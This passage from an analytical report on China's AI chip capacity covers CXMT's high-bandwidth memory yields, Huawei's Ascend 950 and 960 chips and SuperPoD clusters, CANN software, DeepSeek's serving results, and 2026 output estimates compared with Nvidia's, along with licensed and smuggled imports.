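Progress with HBM itself has been slow. In late 2025, some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's yield for HBM3 would probably stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip it in favor of HBM3E, the next generation. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

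Two months later, Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production by the end of the year. They put its yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and said its memory would cost more than foreign HBM3E. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. The two reports are compatible if the August wafers came from what Tom's Hardware calls risk production (*CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*), in which a factory runs wafers before fully proving the process. Mass production could follow in 2027.

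With HBM3-level performance in late 2026, CXMT is about four years behind the memory in the H100, a lag similar to Huawei's in arithmetic speed. In July 2026, Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

CXMT's yields might improve fairly quickly, because inexperience seems to be a bigger problem at this stage than lack of access to export-controlled machines. Zakaria finds that CXMT's current DRAM process is good enough for HBM3 and that the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura make suitable tools for etching the vias. Patel and colleagues note that export controls cover the best bonding machines for HBM3, but that older ones can do the same work more slowly.

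China's other HBM supplier, XMC, is much smaller. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

### Two kinds of memory for one chip

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to Huawei's customers, Xu (2025) presented both of the Ascend 950's memories as the company's own HBM. The 950PR has HiBL 1.0, which he described as cheaper than HBM3E, and the 950DT has HiZQ 2.0. He said the split reflects customers' needs, because AI agents work with ever longer inputs, which require more arithmetic before the first token of an answer, and that arithmetic doesn't need especially fast memory.

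Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. In what appears to be a photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM's very short connections. In early 2026, CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR, the memory used in phones, but had hardly any HBM to offer. Epoch AI therefore thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, though it could be a custom hybrid. Xu's explanation may still be true, but the shortage better explains why Huawei released the version without scarce memory first and the other one three quarters later.

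The 950DT comes with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory, both at 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version has four stacks of eight layers and the larger one four stacks of twelve. At the bonding quality implied by Wang and colleagues' estimate, the larger version uses up about 82 good DRAM dies and the smaller one about 46. Huawei can therefore make about 1.8 times as many 96-gigabyte chips from the same number of good dies.

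Speed could also be a problem. Each stack has to deliver 1 terabyte a second, but the HBM3 standard provides only 0.82. If CXMT's memory is no faster than that, Huawei needs a wider connection to each stack. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design to make up the difference. Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei will present such a design in February 2027, with 4,096 data lines per stack, twice as many as HBM4. More lines would let slow memory deliver data faster but wouldn't give CXMT more wafers or better yields.

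At least some 950DTs have reached customers. The first cluster built with them began operating in mid-November 2026 and cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At $20,000 to $32,000 per chip, the cluster can contain at most about 5,000 to 7,500 of them, and probably contains fewer because the price includes the rest of the equipment.

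### From wafers to chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM by tracing the memory from the wafer to the finished package. It uses Wang and colleagues' figures for CXMT's HBM capacity: 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Average capacity over each year is lower than these year-end figures. Turning a wafer into a finished AI chip also takes five months, so most of a year's chips come from wafers that CXMT started when its capacity was smaller.

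The table roughly reproduces the result for 2026. The first three rows use Epoch AI's assumptions, and the next two use Wang and colleagues' yields. The last row uses the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI applied to earlier Ascends. The number of dies per wafer is a round guess based on the typical size of HBM dies.

| Step | Assumption | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers at CXMT | 30,000 a month at year's end | 360,000 a year at that rate |
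| Growth during the year and five-month delay | Together they cut output to a quarter | 90,000 wafers |
| Huawei's share | 75% of CXMT's, all of XMC's 9,000 | 76,500 wafers |
| Good DRAM dies | 500 per wafer, of which 35% work | 175 per wafer |
| Good stacks | Eight dies each, of which 70% work | 15 per wafer |
| Finished 950DTs | Four stacks each, 80% survive packaging | 3 per wafer, about 235,000 in all |

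Epoch AI similarly models Nvidia's output from the company's share of the world's HBM. Each ratio below is Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's figure with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | almost 200 | about 100 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Total computing power is the product of the first two rows. In this forecast, China's memory makers catch up quickly, but Huawei gets much less computing power from each gigabyte than Nvidia does, and that disadvantage more than triples. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would reach just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Measured by bandwidth, it would be about 3%.

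Some of the growing disadvantage per gigabyte comes from Huawei's own plans. Huawei rates the 96-gigabyte 950DT at a rounded 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 10.4 trillion per gigabyte of memory. The 960DT is twice as fast but has three times the memory, 288 gigabytes, so it performs only about 6.9 trillion per gigabyte. The memory in one 960DT would be enough for three 950DTs, which together would be about 50% faster at 8 bits and have 25% more bandwidth. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT because a large model needs fewer of them, which reduces the traffic between chips. But because Huawei has moved the 960DT forward to early 2027, it will need three times as much HBM per chip sooner.

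The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR, whose memory probably also comes from China. If Huawei makes 750,000 of them in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, its output with Chinese memory would be about 2% of Nvidia's, compared with 0.5% when counting only chips with HBM. Nearly all of the additional output is suited to prefill rather than to writing answers.

### How far off the model could be

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips implies fewer stacks, because a 950DT takes four and a 910C takes eight. The calculation above gives about 1.5 million stacks for CXMT and XMC together, a quarter less than Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT alone. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI's wafer figures also come from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

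The next table changes one assumption at a time in the calculation for 2026.

| Change | 950DTs from Chinese HBM |
|---|---|
| None | 235,000 |
| Overall yield of 20% | 190,000 |
| Overall yield of 30% | 290,000 |
| Overall yield of 70%, as at SK Hynix | 670,000 |
| Huawei gets half of CXMT's HBM instead of 75% | 165,000 |
| All chips have 144 gigabytes | 130,000 |
| CXMT runs 30,000 HBM wafers a month all year, with no delay | 940,000 |

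The timing of CXMT's expansion affects Huawei's output most in 2026, because CXMT's HBM capacity grows sixfold during the year. Expanding a few months earlier or later than Wang and colleagues think would change that output considerably. This effect shrinks as growth slows. If capacity rises evenly between the year-end figures, growth and delay reduce output by a factor of about 1.7 in 2028, compared with 4 in 2026.

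Yield becomes more important later. To make almost 1 million H100e in 2028 with 288-gigabyte chips, Huawei needs about twelve times as much HBM as in 2026. Additional wafers would increase its supply about sevenfold, even with Huawei's share of CXMT's output falling to 65%. The rest of the increase would require CXMT's overall yield to rise from 25% to about 40%. If CXMT instead matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, Huawei could make about 1.6 million H100e, still less than 2% of Nvidia's output.

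The news since the summer suggests that the estimate for 2026 is too high. HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in November 2026 will not be in finished chips until about April 2027. This year's 950DTs must therefore use smuggled memory, CXMT's small early batches of HBM3E, or its HBM3, which it was still struggling to make in June. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs hampered their production, according to Reuters.

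For 2028, the uncertainty about Nvidia is almost as large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip that year to be the Rubin Ultra, which could have from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte of memory and be as fast as Rubin or twice as fast. Even so, Nvidia's total output stays more than 20 times Huawei's throughout Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei has enough logic dies and packaging capacity for its memory. If SMIC or the packaging companies fall behind, Huawei will make fewer chips than the model predicts.

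## Ascend clusters, their software and the models that run on them

Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by joining more of them with very fast links, in what it calls a supernode or SuperPoD. The general term is a scale-up domain, a group of chips that can work on one model almost as if they were a single chip. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which have to exchange partial results many times for every token. Links out of the domain are much slower. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other 71 chips, but only 100 gigabytes a second to other racks, according to Epoch AI.

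### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips

CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, describe the network:

1. Eight AI chips share a server with seven switch chips.
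2. Each of these switch chips has 16 links out of the server, which lead to 16 different second-level switches.
3. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for every server.

The machine has 48 servers with eight chips each, for a total of 384 chips, and the number of ports on a switch limits its size. The links leaving each server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so all 384 chips can send at their full 400 gigabytes a second at once, wherever the data is going. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. Huawei reports that sending data to another server instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

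This takes 448 switch chips, more than one for every AI chip. A larger machine would need switches with more ports, or a third layer of switches.

### The Atlas 950 and Nvidia's rack

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD nominally connects up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network of that size, so it arranges the links in layers. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested.

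Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is the rate at which a chip can put data into this network, but the rate to any particular destination may be lower. If the links leaving a rack could carry a quarter of what its 64 chips can send, and all 64 sent data to other racks at once, each would get only 250 gigabytes a second, less than in CloudMatrix 384. The quarter is an illustration, because Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to work out the real ratio.

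The totals in the table are each chip's peak ratings multiplied by the number of chips. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second, and the Atlas 950 rows assume 950DT chips.

| System | Chips | Network | 16-bit speed | Speed in fastest format | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | non-blocking | 289 | 576 | 1,229 |
| Atlas 950, one pod | 1,024 | layered | 560 | 2,055 | 4,096 |
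| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | layered | 4,481 | 16,441 | 32,768 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | non-blocking | 180 | 972 | 576 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | non-blocking | – | about 2,500 | 1,584 |

CloudMatrix 384 is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 rack at 16 bits, but it uses more than five times as many chips. When each system runs in its fastest number format, CloudMatrix is about 40% slower, though it has twice the memory bandwidth. One Atlas 950 pod outperforms the GB300 rack on every measure in the table, but a Rubin rack is faster than the pod at FP4 with one-fourteenth as many chips. Huawei's large systems are therefore strongest in total memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating answers.

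### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

Huawei's Atlas 950 appears to be in commercial use only in sizes up to 1,024 chips. Huawei announced the 8,192-chip version in September 2025, for delivery in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to 李's *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (2026), it first showed a working machine in public in July 2026, with 1,024 chips. Huawei said in September 2026 that the Atlas 950 was in commercial use. Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) gives its maximum size as 1,024 chips, and TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives the same maximum for Huawei's cloud service. By early December there was no public sign of a customer running the full 8,192 chips.

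Huawei may have lost interest in that version. Its next supernode will link 4,096 Ascend 960s and have about the same 8-bit speed and memory as 8,192 950DTs. Half as many chips should be easier to connect. Huawei plans to sell an air-cooled model in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third, as 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. The complete system will therefore arrive one or two quarters after the 960DT chip.

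Huawei counted more than 750 installations of its older 384-chip design in July and more than 1,000 in September. If all of these are full size, they contain at least 384,000 chips, equal to almost 60% of the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei shipped in 2025.

### Optics, power and failures

At these speeds, copper cables work well only over about a meter, according to 陶's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026). Nvidia keeps its 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper. Huawei needs optical links between racks, with modules at each end that turn electrical signals into light and back. The modules cost money, use power and sometimes fail.

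Huawei plans to use 5,500 optical units close to the chips in its 960 supernode, in place of ordinary plug-in modules. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, says they replace 48,000 modules, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says 40,000. The higher number fits better, because 48,000 modules at 800 gigabits a second carry almost the same total as 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits. The higher number would mean about 12 modules for each AI chip. Huawei says the new units save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, which is more than a fifth of what an Atlas 350 card draws.

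Using more chips also means more failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. Huawei would need about 31,000 Ascend 950DTs to match those chips' 8-bit computing speed. If each 950DT failed as often as the chips in Meta's cluster, the run would stop about 15 times a day, not counting failures in the extra optics.

Huawei promises that its 960 supernode will be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 25 such supernodes. If they fail independently and there are no spares, at least one will be down about 5% of the time.

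### The work that suits a large domain

Large domains are particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, it picks 8 of 256 experts.

Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 Ascend 910Cs, so that each of the chips' 320 dies held one expert per layer, including spare copies of some experts. DeepSeek's own service put three experts on each of 144 Nvidia H800s. With only one expert, a die has fewer weights to read and never has to run several experts in turn. This arrangement requires more communication, since every token has to be sent to its experts and back. But the messages are small, so how quickly chips can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of any one link.

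An experiment in the same paper split each batch of requests in two, so that the chips could compute one half while data for the other half was traveling. This raised the speed of writing answers on CloudMatrix by only 6 to 9%, while the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, reported a 35% gain on H100s. The smaller gain suggests that CloudMatrix's links were already fast enough that its chips spent little time waiting for data.

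The results may not carry over to the layered Atlas 950. Epoch AI expects large SuperPoDs to perform well if software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and poorly if data must repeatedly cross the shared links. Keeping traffic local is harder for training runs that repeatedly exchange large amounts of data across the whole machine.

### CANN and the effect of software

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Developers usually describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. CANN's graph engine turns that description into a plan for the chip and merges steps where it can. CANN's libraries supply kernels, small programs for operations such as multiplying matrices. Its runtime and driver manage the chip's memory and start the kernels.

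A chip's rated speed assumes that its arithmetic units are always busy, but how busy they are depends largely on software. Suppose a model performs two simple operations in a row on a large table of numbers. With two separate kernels, the chip reads the table from memory, writes the intermediate result back, reads it again and writes the final result. With a single merged kernel, it reads the table once and writes the final result once. If memory bandwidth is the limit, the merged version is twice as fast.

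Software can also prepare the next batch while the chip works on the current one, reuse earlier results or spread the work more evenly. These gains multiply, so four independent improvements of 50% each make a program about five times as fast. Epoch AI notes that identical hardware can run more than ten times as fast with one serving program as with another.

Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind CUDA. One reason is that developers tuned most serving programs for CUDA and left Huawei to adapt them, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Huawei published CANN's source code at the end of 2025. By September 2026 Huawei counted 5,200 monthly active developers, and 61% of all developers came from outside the company. Chinese AI companies are short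 of chips, which gives them a strong incentive to help improve CANN. The bottlenecks they find can also guide the design of Huawei's next chips.

### Serving models

The most detailed results for Ascend chips come from Huawei itself. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit whole numbers on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 and compared the speed with published results for Nvidia's chips. The percentages below show how much of each chip's rated 8-bit speed went into useful work. They are based on two operations per active weight and exclude the smaller amount of computation used to relate tokens to one another.

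| System | Prompt tokens per second per chip | Share of rated speed | Answer tokens per second per chip | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 10% |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 8% |
| H800 in DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 15% | 1,850 | 7% |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed on both tasks, more than the 76% expected from the chips' ratings and the 60% that DeepSeek reportedly found. Huawei's headline figure for processing prompts, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes perfectly balanced work. The H100 reaches 7,417 on the same assumption, so the ratio is still about 90%.

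The difference from DeepSeek's result could easily be due to software, since Huawei's engineers had tuned the whole system for this one model. The comparison for writing answers is also less exact than it looks, because both the Ascend and H100 figures are based on the assumption that the model correctly guesses an extra token 70% of the time. Producing answers faster also lowers each chip's total output. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time allowed per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second per chip.

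DeepSeek already serves substantial traffic for its model V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). On December 1, 2026, it added the code it uses on Ascend chips to DeepInfer, its software for serving models. It had released DeepInfer in October with support for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

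Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. That is about twice the speed per user in Huawei's 15-millisecond test, though with a different model and chip. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek's cache already held the results of processing 97.2% of this input, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). The wait was short partly because the system processed only about 2,750 new tokens per request. Utilization can't be calculated from the speed per user alone, because it also depends on how many users each chip served at once.

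DeepSeek says each chip earned 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026). At that rate, a 950DT costing $32,000 would earn back its price in about 80 days. This estimate leaves out electricity, the rest of the equipment and hours with less demand, but it suggests Ascends can be profitable even if they are slower than Nvidia's chips.

The system reportedly used supernodes of only 128 chips. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that an unnamed rival system took 205 milliseconds to produce the first token. DeepSeek has not released its full caching and load-balancing systems, so outsiders can't yet reproduce its results from the code alone.

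DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs to run its models at a datacenter it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Together they would provide as much 8-bit computing power as about 84,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so the datacenter would take half of a year's production.

### Training models

Ascend's record in training is weaker, and most of the favorable evidence is Huawei's own claims. Huawei trains its Pangu models on Ascend chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE, which is slightly larger than DeepSeek-R1, with 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them used per token. Huawei also says that its 384-chip supernode is the only Chinese supernode to have trained a leading model, and that developers have trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend. 杨's account of the speech doesn't name the 40 models or give their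 sizes, so many could be small.

Huawei's figures for utilization in very large training runs are hard to reconcile. At its conference in September 2026, one executive said that its links raise the utilization of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, or 1.75 times. Another cited a simulation in which a cluster of 4,096-chip supernodes achieved 2.75 times the utilization of one built from eight-chip servers, and said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Removing all communication would multiply utilization by 1.75 if communication took 43% of the time, but multiplying it by 2.75 would require 64%. The lower figure is therefore easier to believe, though it is probably also a projection, since The Straits Times reported that month that clusters of 100,000 Ascends were still to come.

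DeepSeek fared much worse when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, Epoch AI reports, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames CANN's immaturity, though one failed project doesn't rule out problems with the chips or the links between them. Huawei has released a new generation of chips since the 910C, but in September 2026 DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies were still training their models largely on Nvidia's chips and using more Chinese chips to run them. These companies are short of chips and under pressure to buy Chinese ones, so their choice of Nvidia is evidence that Ascend is weak at training, and it outweighs Huawei's claims to the contrary.

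Training is harder than serving because all the chips usually have to work in step. If one fails, the whole run may have to restart from its last saved copy. In a serving fleet of 160,000 chips in groups of 128, a failed chip interrupts only one of 1,250 groups. Training also relies more on 16-bit arithmetic, where the 950 is slower than the 910C. Researchers keep changing the model during development, so engineers have to write and test new kernels. Once the model is finished, engineers can spend months fitting it to one kind of chip.

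Ascends can still help Chinese companies train models by taking over serving from other chips. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute in Beijing, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that moving more serving to Chinese chips would free some of the best hardware for developing new models. Every two 950DTs that take over serving could free about one H100, based on the chips' rated 8-bit speeds.

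## How much computing power China makes, buys and smuggles

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Other published estimates for these two years range from 200,000 to 2 million. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire collected several of these estimates and added his own median case and a deliberately high one.

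| Year | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Chips shipped |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips China would make, as forecast in June |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Chips planned |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis, earlier estimate | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Chips shipped |
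| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Chips made |
| 2026 | JPMorgan | 800,000–850,000 | Large dies from Chinese factories |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan | up to 1.6 million | Dies, including some in stock |
| 2026 | McGuire | 1 million or 2 million | Chips made, median and high case |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Chips made |

Some of the disagreement arises only because some figures count dies and others count chips. Huawei's 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips at two dies each, or 600,000 if a quarter failed in packaging. JPMorgan's figure for dies would translate to a little over 300,000 chips.

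The low figures for 2025 probably leave out the chips that Huawei could make from its stocks of TSMC dies and Korean memory. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips may have been reasonable for what Chinese factories could make alone, but it was a poor guide to how many Ascends Chinese customers would get.

The best-known figure for 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips, is less certain than it looks. Half of that total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its estimate matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the two were bound to be fairly close because the estimate relies partly on Huawei's own plans.

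### What 1.5 million Ascends add up to

The 2026 total combines three chips, and the 950DTs include 80,000 with smuggled memory.

| Chip | Number | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

The same method puts Nvidia's output for the year at 23 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that share could be as high as 6%.

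The true figure could easily be lower. If CXMT's delays keep Huawei from making any of the 240,000 950DTs that need Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the total falls to 760,000 H100e. If every 950PR is also the slower 28-core version, the total falls by about another 70,000 H100e, to 3% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's computing power is also growing more slowly than its chip count. If the Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025 were all 910Cs and 910Bs, they equal roughly 580,000 H100 equivalents. The number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, but computing power grows only about 1.5-fold, because the 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit calculations. The computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

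About 44% of Huawei's 2026 total (the 910Cs and some of the 950DTs) depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei will have to replace most of that in 2027 just to keep its total from falling.

### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

McGuire puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These widely quoted figures come from his high case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case, with half as many chips, Huawei's output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 1% by 2027.

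He argues that the United States should keep its export controls, and his argument is stronger if Huawei is weak, so using the high case for the headline was a sensible precaution. It turned out to be needed, because Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both found almost exactly 800,000 chips for 2025, a number he had called very aggressive. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between his two cases.

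His 4% for 2026 agrees with Epoch AI's figure partly by chance. He assumes two million Huawei chips, split equally between the 910C and the 950, which would be about 1.3 million H100e. That is 4% of Nvidia's total only if Nvidia makes about 32 million H100e, and Epoch AI's figure is 23 million. His numbers for Huawei's chips and Nvidia's computing power are both higher than Epoch AI's, and the two differences roughly cancel.

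The drop to 2% in 2027 is less certain. By the same conversion, it implies about 100 million H100e from Nvidia, a level that Epoch AI doesn't expect until 2028. McGuire also assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027, but the company has since moved the 960DT, which is worth about 1 H100e, forward to the start of that year. Huawei's share might therefore fall more slowly than he expected, if the company can get enough memory for the new chip.

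### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own AI chips, but good public counts are hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks only Huawei among Chinese designers, so its figures for Chinese production are somewhat too low.

Memory supply gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026. With the yields used earlier for Huawei, the remaining 25% is about 340,000 stacks, enough for fewer than 70,000 chips like the 950DT. If Huawei took 80% of the foreign stacks that Chinese companies bought in 2024, the other designers also had about 2.6 million of those. At eight stacks per chip, as in the 910C, these would supply about 325,000 chips over two or three years.

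On these assumptions, the other designers' combined output equals perhaps a quarter of Huawei's in a good year, and less once the stockpile is gone. They could make more by using ordinary memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR. Epoch AI expects their share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory to rise to 35% by 2028.

Chinese chips appear to play a larger role when measured by market share than by computing power. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) forecast that imported chips would fall from 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to about 42% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would reach 40%. The 2025 forecast leaves out smuggled chips and those bought in earlier years.

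### Licensed sales from Nvidia

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, by the time the US restricted exports of the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip like the H100 and worth about 1 H100e. McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

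In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips but that deliveries were still negligible. China began admitting H200s case by case in August, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones. The American licenses reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips have to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice that means Hong Kong, which can't supply the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware).

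Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but said on November 17, 2026, that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia left Chinese data-center revenue out of its next forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

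If H200s cost about $25,000 each, as H100s did in two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 96,000 of them. That is about 3% of the 3 million that McGuire feared and a ninth of Huawei's output for the year. If the $2.4 billion includes chips in Hong Kong, the number on the mainland is lower.

Beijing refused the H20, and when it was offered a much better chip in 2026, it still turned most of the deliveries away. Both refusals fit the explanation of Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks Beijing prefers to build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News. McGuire considered the H20 refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but the second refusal counts against this.

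### Smuggled chips

In 2025, smugglers may have brought almost as much computing power into China as Huawei made. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in 480,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) that year and 660,000 over 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would provide more than half.

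Smugglers have to divert every chip from a legal supply chain and then sell it in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total from both the diversions and the sales.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. In its middle case, Epoch AI assumes that only a quarter of diverted chips are ever reported, which would put the total at 1.1 million. The estimate falls to about 530,000 after allowing for the chance that some allegations are false and some chips never reached China.

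The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds the chips that buyers import themselves, for a total of about 700,000.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both have very wide ranges. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total behind the first. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

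Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Large-scale smuggling on that route would probably produce a gap of about this size, though mismatched trade statistics can also have innocent causes.

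It is unclear whether smuggling rose or fell in 2026. Authorities broke up several large operations, which should have reduced the flow. But the Supermicro indictment describes a scheme that was still growing and had switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which provide more computing power per smuggled box.

### Rented capacity abroad

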